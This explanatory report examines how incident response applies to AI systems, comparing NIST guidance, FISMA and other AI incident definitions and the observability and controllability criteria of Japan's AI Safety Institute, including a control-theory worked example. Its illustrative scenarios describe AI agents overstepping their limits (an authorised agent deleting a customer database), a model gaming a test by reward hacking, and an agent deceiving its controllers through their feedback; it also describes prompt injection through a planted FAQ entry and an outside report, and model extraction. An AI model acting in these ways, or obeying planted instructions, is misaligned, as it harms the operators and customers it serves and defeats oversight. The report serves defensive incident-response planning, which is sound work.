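# Criteria for evaluating incident response to AI systems

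## How conventional incident response works

Incident response means preparing for, detecting, analysing, containing, recovering from and learning from harmful events in computer systems. It was developed to deal with break-ins, viruses and floods of hostile network traffic. AI systems can fail in other ways, such as when a chatbot gives out personal data that it should never have retrieved or an automated assistant ships an order that nobody placed. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, proposes two criteria for judging how well an organisation can deal with such events. Observability is how far responders can see what an AI system is doing and why. Controllability is how far they can limit its effects, if possible by acting only on the faulty part. The institute intends both criteria as extensions of existing security practice and uses guidance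 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as its reference point.

### What a response team does

A security response team (often called a CSIRT, for computer security incident response team) receives reports of possible incidents, works out which are real, and acts to limit the damage. The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012) says that most teams also monitor intrusion alarms, and some circulate warnings about new threats or train other staff. Incident handlers, who do the hands-on work, may be employees, contractors or a cloud provider's specialists.

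Incident handlers rarely make every decision themselves. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) note in the current NIST guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, that senior leaders may keep the decision to shut down or rebuild a critical service. Lawyers advise on evidence and notification, press officers handle the media, and the owners of the affected systems know what most needs restoring. The written policy should settle in advance who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, because that decision often has to be made at night.

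### A stolen password, from start to finish

Suppose an attacker tricks a payroll administrator into typing her password into a fake login page, then uses it to log in to the company's payroll server at 2 a.m. The response steps in this example follow the 2012 guide.

A response team has to prepare well before an incident. A prepared team has contact lists and a rule for what to do if nobody answers (the guide suggests waiting perhaps fifteen minutes, then going a level higher). It has network diagrams, a list of critical servers and clean copies of the operating system for rebuilding. It keeps baselines, which are records of normal activity, and cryptographic hashes of important files, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. It has decided how long to keep logs, because a break-in may not be discovered until weeks or months later. It also keeps its machines' clocks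 synchronized. If three machines log one attack at 12:07:01, 12:10:35 and 11:07:06, somebody must first work out that the entries describe the same attack. Preparation also includes ordinary prevention, such as giving administrators only the access their jobs require.

The use of a stolen password is hard to detect. Cichonski and colleagues distinguish precursors, which are signs that an incident may be coming, from indicators, which are signs that one may have happened or be under way. They warn that most attacks have no precursor. A stolen password also produces few indicators, because the login succeeds at the first attempt, there may be no malware, and the password check works as designed. The login stands out because it departs from the account's baseline, coming at an unusual hour and from an unfamiliar address. The resulting alert arrives among the thousands or even millions that an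 organisation's sensors can raise in a day, many of them false.

An analyst begins with triage, deciding whether the alert is real, how serious it is and who must act. To corroborate the alert, she checks the firewall log for the source address, the application log for the username, and the server's own log for the files that the account opened. She then calls the administrator, who says she was asleep at the time, which confirms that the alert is real. From the first suspicion, the handlers write down every step and its time. Ideally they work in pairs, so that one can keep the record while the other handles the incident.

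The team then ranks the incident against its other work. The 2012 guide offers three scales for this: functional impact, information impact and recoverability. Here there is no functional impact, since payroll still runs, but the information impact is serious because employees' personal data are exposed. Recoverability is mixed, because the team can rebuild a server in a predictable time but cannot undo the exposure of salary records that the attacker has copied and published.

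Containment means stopping the incident from growing. The guide's checklist puts preserving evidence first, so a handler copies whatever would be lost (the contents of memory, open sessions, network connections) and takes an image of the whole disk. The team then chooses between disabling the account, which keeps payroll running, and taking the server off the network. The criteria include the likely damage, the need for evidence, the service's importance to others, the resources the measure requires, how fully it contains the incident, and how long it has to last. Disabling the account takes little effort and affects little else, but it works only if the attacker has no other access, such as a second account he has already created. Disconnecting the server is more reliable, but some malware checks its connection at intervals and destroys the disk's contents when the check fails. Some organisations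 let an intruder continue so they can watch him. The guide accepts this only inside a sandbox, an isolated imitation of the real system, and after the team has talked to its lawyers.

Eradication removes whatever the attacker left behind and closes the way in. Handlers search other machines for the same account, address and tools, and return to detection and analysis whenever they find a match, so the phases can repeat. In recovery, administrators restore the server from a clean backup or rebuild it, change passwords, install missing patches and confirm that payroll runs correctly. They often add logging for a while because attackers tend to return to systems they have breached.

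The last step is a review meeting, held within several days of the incident's end. It covers what happened and when, whether staff followed the procedures, whether the procedures were adequate, and what information staff needed sooner. In this example, the review might lead to requiring a second login factor, so that a password alone no longer opens the server. Cichonski and colleagues call learning and improving one of the most important parts of incident response and the most often omitted.

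### From the 2004 handbook to the 2025 profile

NIST's guidance on incident response goes back to *Establishing a Computer Security Incident Response Capability (CSIRC)* (1991), which Special Publication 800-61 replaced in January 2004. The first edition of SP 800-61, *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Grance, Kent and Kim, 2004), already had the four phases of the payroll case: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. It had separate chapters on denial of service, malicious code, unauthorised access, inappropriate usage and combinations of these. A stolen password would have fallen under unauthorised access, which had its own checklist.

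Scarfone, Grance and Masone (2008) wrote the first revision of NIST's Computer Security Incident Handling Guide. The second revision, by Cichonski and colleagues, kept the four-phase response cycle but dropped the chapters on particular kinds of incident.

Revision 3, published in April 2025, is a full rewrite and a different kind of document. Nelson and colleagues argue that the details of response now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one static publication to cover them. Another reason they give is that incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and narrow and were usually over in a day or two, so a separate team could deal with each in turn, whereas incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. This somewhat overstates the change, since the 2012 guide already warned that recovery from a large incident could take months. But the publication's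 purpose did change. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, describes the original as helping organisations build a new function, and revision 3 as treating response as integral to an organisation's whole security strategy.

The new structure comes from the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general catalogue of security outcomes, which dates from 2014 and reached version 2.0 in 2024. The framework sorts outcomes under six functions:

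- Govern: set strategy, expectations and policy, and monitor them.
- Identify: understand the organisation's assets and current risks, and find improvements.
- Protect: use safeguards against those risks.
- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks.
- Respond: act on an incident once someone has detected it.
- Recover: restore the affected assets and operations.

Revision 3 is a "Community Profile" of this framework, meaning a version adapted for one group, here everyone who responds to incidents. It rates each of the framework's outcomes as high, medium or low priority for incident response and adds recommendations to many of them.

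In the Japanese document, the AI Safety Institute correctly says that revision 3 aligns with the Cybersecurity Framework, but it wrongly attributes the four-stage process to that revision. The last edition that NIST built on the cycle was revision 2. Revision 3 reproduces the four-phase diagram under the caption "Previous incident response life cycle model". Nelson and colleagues relate the two models as follows.

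| Phase in the earlier cycle | Framework functions in revision 3 |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify (all categories), Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, Identify (Improvement category) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement category) |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement category) |

The functions differ from the old phases in substance as well as name. Lessons can now come from any activity at any time, rather than only at the end. Govern, Identify and Protect are broader risk management activities that support incident response but are not part of it. Analysis is split between Detect and Respond. The table pairs "detection and analysis" with Detect, but in the detailed profile Detect covers analysis only until someone declares an incident. Reconstructing events and searching for a root cause fall under Respond.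 The Japanese institute ties observability to the whole of the old "detection and analysis" phase, so in the framework's terms that criterion covers Detect and a good part of Respond.

The misattribution does limited harm, because Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to use whichever life cycle suits them. But it sends readers who want to check the institute's comparison with conventional practice to revision 3, when most of the step-by-step detail on handling an incident is in the superseded revision 2. Revision 3 mentions AI only in passing, in a list of other risks that should inform decisions during an incident. In May 2026 Nelson was still asking which example incidents would justify new guidance for AI.

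### Preventive and detective controls

Security staff call any measure that reduces risk a control. A preventive control aims to stop an incident from happening. Examples include a second login factor, a promptly applied patch, and a firewall that blocks all traffic not expressly permitted. A detective control, such as the alert about the two o'clock login, aims to reveal an incident that has happened or is under way. Many security and audit texts add a third kind, the corrective control, which limits or repairs the damage, such as disabling the administrator's account.

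The AI Safety Institute uses only the first two terms, and it uses the second more broadly. It describes detective controls as aiming to minimise damage when incidents occur, which includes containment and recovery as well as detection. So when it argues that AI calls for stronger detective controls because nobody can identify every risk beforehand, it is arguing for better response as well as better detection.

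### What the method takes for granted

The payroll case went smoothly partly because the system had properties that make incident response easier. Neither NIST revision lists these properties, but the instructions in both depend on them. The AI Safety Institute names several in arguing that AI lacks them.

The response team knows the system's components in advance. Nelson and colleagues recommend current, automatically updated inventories of hardware, software and suppliers' services. Baselines and file hashes are useful only if what they describe stays fairly stable. According to the institute, designers of conventional systems could define anomalies and logging requirements beforehand because the components were relatively fixed.

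The team can reproduce the fault. The 2012 guide recommends that handlers keep spare machines for testing malware and work on a disk image instead of the original. Both practices rely on the malware behaving in the laboratory much as it did on the server.

Conventional incident response relies mainly on logs for evidence, though they have never held all of it. Cichonski and colleagues write of handlers facing "ambiguous, contradictory, and incomplete symptoms", and suggest capturing network traffic when the existing records have too little detail. Still, the method assumes that a patient analyst with enough logs can establish what happened.

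Eradication means finding the exploited weakness and patching it, after which the same attack should fail. In the payroll case, changing the password serves as the patch, but it doesn't make the administrator less likely to trust another fake page.

Finally, the team can isolate the affected part. Conventional systems divide into parts with known boundaries, so a handler who disables one account can be fairly sure what else will stop working. The AI Safety Institute lists the usual units of containment as devices, servers, clients, networks, processes, applications and accounts.

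Conventional systems meet these conditions imperfectly. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that after a highly sophisticated intrusion, when nobody knows everything the attacker did, the organisation may have to replace the hardware of every compromised machine. A fair evaluation compares AI systems with this imperfect practice rather than with an ideal.

### Some AI vocabulary

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input into an output. A language model takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour comes largely from its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that a training process adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Engineers don't write the weights themselves and can't read them the way they read code. In most deployed systems, the weights stay fixed between releases.

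The context is all the input a model receives when it produces an answer: the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results that the surrounding software has added. The same weights can produce quite different behavior in a different context. Many systems also choose their words partly at random, so the same context may produce different answers.

An agent is an AI system that works on a task in several steps by choosing and using tools. It might search a database, run a program, read the result and then send an order to a warehouse, with no person approving each step.

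In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents when a user asks a question, and a model answers from them. A company can keep such a system current by updating the documents, without retraining the model. The answers depend on whatever is in the document store, including anything false, confidential or malicious.

Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel, as text. An attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In one of the AI Safety Institute's hypothetical scenarios, a production-planning agent reads an outside report containing a planted command and ships an order that nobody authorised. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password, because the agent already has the access required to ship goods.

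## What counts as an AI incident

When the payroll administrator said she had been asleep, the team knew that somebody had used her account without permission and that this was a security incident. AI systems also cause harm when nobody has broken in, and organisations disagree about which of those events a response team should handle. An evaluator has to settle which events count before assessing a team, since it makes no sense to fault the team for ignoring an event that its own rules exclude.

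### The statutory definition and "lawful authority"

US practice starts from the definition of an incident in the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014* (FISMA). An occurrence qualifies if, "without lawful authority", it jeopardizes, or is about to jeopardize, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or a computer system. It also qualifies if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. Congress wrote this definition for federal agencies, but NIST also uses it in revision 3 of its incident response guide, and the AI Safety Institute copies it as its definition of a plain "incident".

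The payroll break-in easily meets the jeopardy test, because the attacker read salary records and had no authority to do so. Suppose instead that a company gives an AI agent an account that can change its customer database and asks it to remove duplicate entries. The agent deletes the whole database, so the company loses both the integrity and the availability of its data. But the company issued the account deliberately, with permission to delete, and nobody stole it.

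Whether the agent acted "without lawful authority" depends on what authority means. The agent had authority in the sense of access rights granted by the company, but not in the sense of permission for this particular action, because nobody wanted the database deleted. The Act's list of definitions covers integrity, confidentiality and availability, but not lawful authority.

The policy test helps only if someone has already written the right rule. The deletion is an incident if company policy forbids automated accounts from deleting live data without approval, but it may be only an outage if the company has no such policy.

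The gap isn't new, since a human administrator who deletes the wrong table raises the same puzzle. It matters more with agents, which may hold broad permissions and choose their own steps. Investigators can also ask the administrator what she was trying to do, and her answer will probably be useful.

NIST invited comments on agent security in January 2026 through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, and received more than 80 substantive replies in March. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a roundup of the replies, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both said FISMA and NIST's incident response guide don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. This argument is hard to dismiss as self-serving, because both companies sell agents and a definition that covered such cases would include more of their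 own products' failures.

Despite the criticism, many respondents, including Microsoft, wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than start again. Wallsten and Oh Lam describe this as the most common position. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, the official digest by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), also records wide agreement that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant to agents but need adaptation.

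### Definitions based on behaviour

The AI Safety Institute separately defines an AI incident as behaviour by an AI system that deviates "from ethical norms or safety standards in unexpected ways" and exceeds the risk tolerance of society or of an organisation. This definition doesn't mention permissions, so it avoids the puzzle about the deleted database. It also doesn't mention harm.

The conditions the definition does impose are hard to apply. An organisation that has never stated its risk tolerance can't say when an event exceeds it. Society and the organisation may also disagree about what is tolerable, and the definition doesn't specify whose tolerance prevails. For example, the maker of a companion app might be content with flattering replies that keep people talking. The word "unexpected" is also a problem, because a developer who has documented a failing in advance could argue that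 its next appearance was expected.

The institute also observes that staff may not recognise an AI incident when it happens. They often detect it as an ordinary cybersecurity incident and link it to the AI system only when they analyse its cause. That seems realistic, but it means a team may be well into its response before it can classify the event as an AI incident.

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, uses a broader definition. According to its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), an AI incident is "undesirable or unexpected behavior" in an AI system that results in immediate or "potential" harm to people or property, whether direct or indirect. Because the behavior doesn't have to be unexpected, a well-known failing still counts if it is undesirable, and the word "potential" includes near misses. The drawback is that a popular chatbot could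 produce a great many incidents, since a wrong drug dose would count even if the user ignored it.

In-Q-Tel's definition also requires the system to behave badly, which some attacks don't involve. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many questions and uses the answers, which may all be correct, to build a copy of it. A 2021 white paper from In-Q-Tel lists model extraction as an AI incident, so the organisation's examples include cases outside its definition.

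In-Q-Tel also produced the best-known count of how often attackers are involved in AI incidents. In 2021, it and the law firm BNH.AI analysed 169 incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021. According to Brennen, 95% were unintentional, meaning they involved no attacker, which leaves eight or nine that did.

This figure can't be applied to the present because the sample ends before ChatGPT and the spread of agents that read untrusted web pages and act on them. The sample also includes only incidents that the press reported. A company has little reason to publicise an attack on its model and may never notice one, which would make attackers look rarer than they were. But dull failures, such as a forecasting model that slowly gets worse, also tend to go unreported, and most involve no attacker, so the figure could be too high or too low.

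Better counting would not solve all of these problems. In the talk abstracts collected in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University criticises AI incident records for relying on second-hand accounts of failures, and Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database warns that isolated incidents reveal little about how likely a failure is to recur. The figure still shows that a team that responded only to attacks would have had nothing to do in nearly all of the AI failures reported in the news up to 2021.

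### Attacks on AI and harm caused by AI

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, proposes classifying incidents by the AI system's role. In an "AI cybersecurity incident" the system is attacked, while in an "AI-induced incident" its use or failure causes the harm.

For attacks, they borrowed a working definition from a playbook of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between the US cybersecurity agency CISA and industry. The definition follows FISMA's jeopardy test and extends protection to the AI system, other systems it enables or creates, and information stored on any of them. The examples include prompt injection, model theft, poisoned training data and tampering with suppliers' models or hardware. The definition keeps the phrase "without lawful authority" but omits the policy test, so it is narrower than the statute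 for the authorised agent.

The deleted database counts as an AI-induced incident, because the working definition requires only that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. Raunak and Cihon list malicious uses, such as help with making a bioweapon, and malfunctions. The malfunctions include hallucination (confidently making things up), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (earning a good score in a way the designers didn't intend). They add that NIST may limit the harms it considers, for example to national security and public safety. That limit would again exclude a retailer's lost customer database.

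Some events fit more than one category. Suppose the attacker in the payroll case had used a language model to write the fake login page. Nelson calls this role "deceiver" and puts it outside the working definition of an attack on AI, since nobody attacked the model. The stolen password would still be an ordinary security incident, and the payroll team would handle it as before. McGregor finds another overlap in misuse. If a hosted model serves a request it is not supposed to serve, he counts that as a security incident. The same answer from a model with no such restriction would be misuse only. The classification here, as with FISMA's policy test, depends on whether the operator had set a rule.

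NIST planned a workstream for each category. One would update its cybersecurity incident response practices to cover attacks on AI. The other would produce recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunction, focused mainly on national security and public safety. NIST planned this work because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to include AI in the standards and response frameworks that incident response teams use.

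The promised update for attacks had not appeared by November 2026. A bulletin of 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announced a report on the May workshop, which had drawn more than 400 participants, and listed the revision of the incident response guide as future work. ("SI" here means AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that an executive order in September told US agencies to make the substitution.)

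Guidance on malfunctions is more substantial. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) contains ten voluntary practices and introduces the term "SI control incident". Such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which its operator defines the task or ensures human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit, and the event may or may not affect anyone outside. An event that fell short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it is a near-miss.

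This definition comes close to answering Anthropic and Microsoft. It relies on the operator's intentions instead of legal authority, so an agent with valid permissions can still cause a control incident, even if nobody wrote down the rule it broke. The drawback is that somebody has to decide afterwards what the operator implicitly wanted. That is easy in the case of the deleted database, but it would be much harder if the operator had asked the agent to "clean up" and the agent had deleted records that only one department still used.

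NIST, NSA and CISA do not count actions that result from prompt injection as control incidents, because an adversary instructed them. They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. The exclusion of prompt injection is logical but inconvenient for responders. If an agent starts emailing customer records to strangers, the event is a control incident only if nobody planted an instruction, and finding that out may take days.

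### Five hard cases

The table applies each definition to five events that organisations might dispute. Several answers are judgements about how a reasonable reader would apply the wording.

| Case | FISMA | AI Safety Institute | In-Q-Tel | NIST workshop | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poisoned document makes a chatbot promise refunds | Yes if the attacker altered the company's files; arguable if the chatbot read the attacker's own web page | Probably, if the losses exceed the company's tolerance | Yes | Yes, as an attack | No, because an adversary gave the instruction |
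| An authorised agent deletes a database | Unclear, unless it broke a law or policy | Yes, if it breaches a safety standard and exceeds tolerance | Yes | Yes, as a malfunction, unless NIST narrows the harms | Yes, if the deletion was uninstructed and outside the task |
| A model flatters a user into delusion | No | Probably, though such flattery is hardly "unexpected" now | Yes | Yes, as a malfunction, with the same proviso | No |
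| A model slowly loses accuracy | No | Only once the errors exceed tolerance | Yes, if harm is possible | Only once it causes harm | No |
| A model cheats in a test, with no outside harm | Usually no, unless it broke a security rule | Depends on the developer's tolerance | Arguable, depending on "potential harm" | No, for want of harm | Yes, if it significantly breached the test's limits; otherwise perhaps a near-miss |

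The case of the flattered user shows that FISMA is far from a general definition of AI failure. The model's data are intact, the service is running and no unauthorized person has gained access. A security team working from FISMA alone would have no reason to open a case, even if the user was doing very badly.

Slow loss of accuracy is difficult for a different reason, which is that it has no obvious start and most incident procedures need one. In one of the workshop abstracts, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services notes that silent drift in a model's behaviour may not set off conventional alerts. For example, a fraud detector might catch 95% of fraudulent payments in January and 80% in December. Under the AI Safety Institute's definition, this could become an incident on the day the rate falls below the company's limit, say 90%, if the company has set a limit and measures against it. Otherwise,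 the first sign may be a customer complaint.

NIST's proposal is inconsistent on cases like the cheating model. Raunak and Cihon name reward hacking as an example of an AI-induced incident, but their working definition requires harm, and a model that finds the answer key in a sealed test has harmed nobody. The October definition handles this case better because it expressly covers evaluation. But a model that only exploits a badly written scoring rule may not have compromised any control, and people could dispute whether its action was "significant".

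Part of the disagreement arises because definitions serve different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body, separates incident response from reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority, and recommends defining reporting precisely. A legal duty to report probably needs a narrow definition. A response team can use a wider one, since looking briefly into a minor event does little harm compared with missing a serious one.

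In-Q-Tel's wording seems the most usable of the five for starting a response, because an analyst can apply it to what she sees before anyone has established the cause, found an attacker or argued about permissions. It must be combined with FISMA's tests to catch the theft of a model that behaves normally throughout, and with the control-incident test to catch a breach of limits inside a laboratory. A trigger this wide will bring in many trivial events, so the team also needs severity thresholds to decide which deserve more than a first look.

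## Observability and controllability as criteria

Once a team has opened a case, its options depend on how observable and controllable the AI system is. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, has had exact definitions of both terms since the early 1960s, but the AI Safety Institute defines them more loosely.

### The institute's definitions

In the approach book, observability is how far people can monitor an AI system's "basis for decision-making, internal state, and data flow" in real time. It corresponds to the detection and analysis phase of incident response, and the institute calls it a key indicator for finding root causes quickly and accurately. Controllability is how far people can minimise the impact of the system's autonomous behaviour "based on the situation". It corresponds to containment, eradication and recovery, and the institute treats it as an indicator of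 "localized and dynamic control". Localised control acts only on the faulty part, and dynamic control changes its target as the system and the incident change.

The institute doesn't define data flow, internal state or decision basis, the three things that responders should observe, but one of its hypothetical scenarios helps to tell them apart. Company I runs a call centre chatbot that answers from a database of frequently asked questions. An attacker hides an instruction in one entry, and the chatbot starts telling customers that all returns are free. The data flow here consists of the customer's question, the entries the system fetched and the reply. The internal state includes the conversation in the model's context, the activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer), any stored memory and the settings. The decision basis is whatever led the model to promise free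 returns, here the planted entry. Data flow is usually the easiest to record because it passes between separate programs. Responders generally have to infer the decision basis from everything else.

The AI Safety Institute's summary edition defines both terms differently. It defines observability as how well people can understand the system's state, decisions and data flows. This is a higher bar than monitoring them, since a company that runs its own model can record every activation without knowing what any of them means. It defines controllability as the ability to "halt, modify, or otherwise control AI behavior" to reduce the impact, a lower bar that an off switch alone would meet. Evaluators should therefore say which edition they are using.

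The institute presumably uses "in real time" to mean that the system should record events as they happen and let responders read the record immediately if they need to. A strict reading would exclude a log that an investigator opens the next morning, but much of the analysis in any incident happens afterwards, and the institute also wants histories from which investigators can recreate an incident.

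In the slide presentation *AI-IRS*, Nimura (2026), the institute's chief researcher, calls the two axes "core, measurable criteria", but neither the slides nor the approach book gives a unit or scale. Nimura also acknowledges that the book doesn't specifically describe organisational readiness. The criteria mainly assess what the AI system makes possible, so a company could do well on both without having anyone on call overnight.

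### The four quadrants

The institute combines the two criteria into four quadrants:

| | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| **Observable** | Ideal | Limited Control |
| **Unobservable** | Limited Observation | Unmanaged |

As an example of Limited Control, suppose a retailer rents an AI agent that sets the prices in its online shop. The vendor provides a live feed of every price change and the data behind it, but only the vendor's support desk can pause the agent. At 9 p.m., the retailer's staff see the agent misread a competitor's page and price a television at one dollar. They know what is wrong and why, but they cannot have the agent paused until the support desk opens.

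Company I's chatbot is an example of Limited Observation. In the institute's account, the chatbot's promises spread on social media within hours and the resulting returns paralyse the warehouse. The developer reports that its model is working normally, the firm that adapted the model finds nothing odd in its training logs, and Company I suspends its use of AI. The institute labels this outcome "unmanaged", which doesn't fit its own definitions. Company I could stop the chatbot and did, but it lacked the information to find the cause, so it stopped far more than it needed to. That matches the institute's description of Limited Observation. The label affects what the company should fix first, because a switch for each FAQ entry would be of little use to staff who can't tell which entry is bad.

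A better example of an Unmanaged system is a model whose developer has published the weights. A stranger downloads them, trains away the refusals and uses the model to send harassing messages from his own computer. The developer receives no logs from that copy and cannot stop it. The stranger can see and control a good deal, so the same system belongs in different quadrants for different people.

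The institute illustrates the Ideal quadrant with Company I again, this time better equipped. Monitoring flags the suspicious FAQ edit immediately, the system switches to a backup copy, and customers keep getting correct answers. The model can stay the same, since the improvement comes from the monitoring and the switch. Even here, the company sees only part of what the definition covers, because it knows which entry changed but not how the model's weights would have turned that entry into a promise.

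These examples also show a weakness in the scheme. Both definitions describe matters of degree, but the quadrants require a yes or a no, and the institute doesn't say where to draw the lines. For example, if the retailer could pause its pricing agent within ten minutes, the agent would be controllable in a slow incident but practically uncontrollable in a fast one. According to its introduction, the approach book gives specific requirements for each quadrant, but its later chapters are organised by type of system, with RAG in one part and agents in another.

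### The same words in control theory

Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, credits both concepts to the engineer and mathematician Rudolf Kalman. The textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* explains them in terms of a system's state, the set of numbers that describes its condition at a given moment. Controllability is the ability to steer the state to any chosen value in a finite time with suitable inputs. Observability is the ability to work out the state from the inputs and outputs over a finite time. For example, engineers often can't directly measure the temperatures and pressures inside a running engine, so they infer them from what they can measure.

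For a system that changes in steps, the standard linear model is:

x' = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Here x is the current state and x' is the state one step later. The input u is what the operator does, and the output y is what the sensor shows. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B describes how the input affects the state, and C describes how the output depends on the state.

An office and a storeroom have temperatures x₁ and x₂, measured in degrees above the outdoor air, and each time step is an hour. The office has a thermometer and a unit that can heat or cool. The storeroom has neither, so B is the column (1, 0) and C is the row (1, 0).

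With the unit off, the thermometer shows Cx now and CAx an hour later. These two equations in two unknowns have a single solution if the matrix with rows C and CA has rank 2, meaning neither row is a multiple of the other. The system is then observable. If both rooms start at zero, the state after two hours is AB times the first hour's heating plus B times the second hour's. The system is controllable if the matrix with columns B and AB has rank 2, because the operator can then produce any pair of temperatures.

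Suppose a fan blows air from the storeroom into the office, so that A has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.8). Each hour the office keeps nine-tenths of its warmth and gains a tenth of the storeroom's. The storeroom keeps four-fifths of its warmth and gains nothing from the office. With the unit off, the thermometer shows 10 degrees and, an hour later, 9.4. The office's warmth accounts for 9 of those 9.4 degrees, so the other 0.4 came from the storeroom, which must have been at 4 degrees at the first reading. The operator has learned the storeroom's temperature without entering it, but she can't change it from the office, because no air flows from the office to the storeroom.

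With the fan turned round, A has the rows (0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0.8). The operator can now control the storeroom's temperature by heating or cooling the office. If both rooms start at zero, she heats the office by 10 degrees in the first hour and cools it by 9 in the second, which leaves the office at zero and the storeroom at 1. The thermometer shows 0, 10 and 0. If the storeroom had started at 5 degrees, it would have ended at 4.2, but the thermometer would have shown the same readings, so she can't tell the storeroom's temperature from them.

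| | Fan blows into the office | Fan blows into the storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of A | (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.8) | (0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0.8) |
| Rows C and CA | (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), rank 2 | (1, 0) and (0.9, 0), rank 1 |
| Columns B and AB | (1, 0) and (0.9, 0), rank 1 | (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), rank 2 |
| Storeroom temperature | Operator can infer it but not steer it | Operator can steer it but not infer it |
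| Matching quadrant | Limited Control | Limited Observation |

For systems that change in steps, the textbook explains that the test on B and AB strictly checks for reachability, which means the operator can get from zero to any state. Some authors use "controllability" only for getting from any state back to zero. By that definition, a system that resets itself to zero at every step is controllable even if its lever does nothing. The two properties are equivalent when A has an inverse, as it does in both examples.

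The AI Safety Institute uses none of this mathematics. Its approach book contains no equations and cites only NIST's incident response guide, a G7 paper on inventories of AI components, a NIST project on AI cybersecurity and a United Nations model law on automated contracts. The comparison with control theory is still useful if it isn't taken too far.

### What carries over

Observability and controllability are separate properties, so better logging would not have helped the retailer stop its pricing agent. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), however, requires a controllable system both to show its state to a controller and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Under that definition, a system that people can stop but not observe isn't controllable, so the Limited Observation quadrant would be empty. A company that claims "controllability"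 in a contract should say which meaning it intends.

Both properties also depend on where the sensors and controls are. When the fan blows into the office, moving the heating unit to the storeroom makes the system controllable. When the fan is reversed, moving the thermometer to the storeroom makes the system observable. Neither move changes A. Similarly, the retailer could make its pricing agent more controllable by getting its own pause button, without retraining the model.

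Gilbert proved that any linear system of the kind he studied divides into four parts, one for each combination of controllable and observable. Only the part with both properties determines how the output responds to the input, so a test that compares inputs with outputs can miss the other three, even if they are doing damage. For example, if something is smouldering in the storeroom while the fan blows into it, the storeroom's warmth might grow by a tenth each hour instead of shrinking by a fifth. After 25 hours the warmth would be more than ten times what it was, and the office thermometer would not have registered the change.

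The institute assigns a whole system to one quadrant, but Gilbert sorts the parts of a system, which also suggests a better way to use the quadrants: classify each part separately. An agent's purchases might be visible and easy to block, while its stored memory is easy to erase but hard to interpret, and one label for the whole agent would hide that difference. An evaluator still can't assume that a system is controllable and observable because each component is. Gilbert shows that connecting two systems, each controllable and observable by itself, can produce a combination that is neither.

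### What does not carry over

The rank tests show only whether a system is observable or controllable, while the institute wants to know how observable or controllable it is. The system in the office example passes the observability test, but an operator with an inaccurate thermometer may not learn much about the storeroom. Only a tenth of the storeroom's warmth reaches the office each hour, so an error of 0.1 degrees in the second reading produces an error of a whole degree in the estimate of the storeroom's temperature.

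A more basic difficulty is that incident response has no agreed state variables. In the office example, they are two temperatures. For a language model, they could be the text in its context, its activations, the records in its memory or broader conditions such as "has followed a planted instruction", and the choice affects whether the system counts as observable or controllable. The linear model also assumes that A is fixed, but an AI system's behaviour can change whenever somebody updates a document or adds a tool.

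Control theory also assumes that a system doesn't deceive its controllers through the sensors. A thermometer can be inaccurate, but the room doesn't change its temperature because someone is about to take a reading. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) analyzes a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent reads online conversations and flags bomb plots. The human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged messages and compare the agent's flags with threats they hear of elsewhere. They can correct the agent by retraining it or changing its standing instructions. In one of the paper's scenarios, the agent deceives the controllers through the feedback they rely on.

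Several researchers have nonetheless applied the formal definitions to AI models. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) counts a language model as controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text leads the model to that sentence almost certainly within a limited number of steps. A response team wants nearly the opposite, because an attacker could also steer such a model to any of those sentences by supplying suitable text, as in prompt injection. ISO/IEC avoids this problem by defining a controller as an authorised person or other outside agent. The institute's definition doesn't mention authority, but it is about reducing harm, so an attacker's influence presumably doesn't count.

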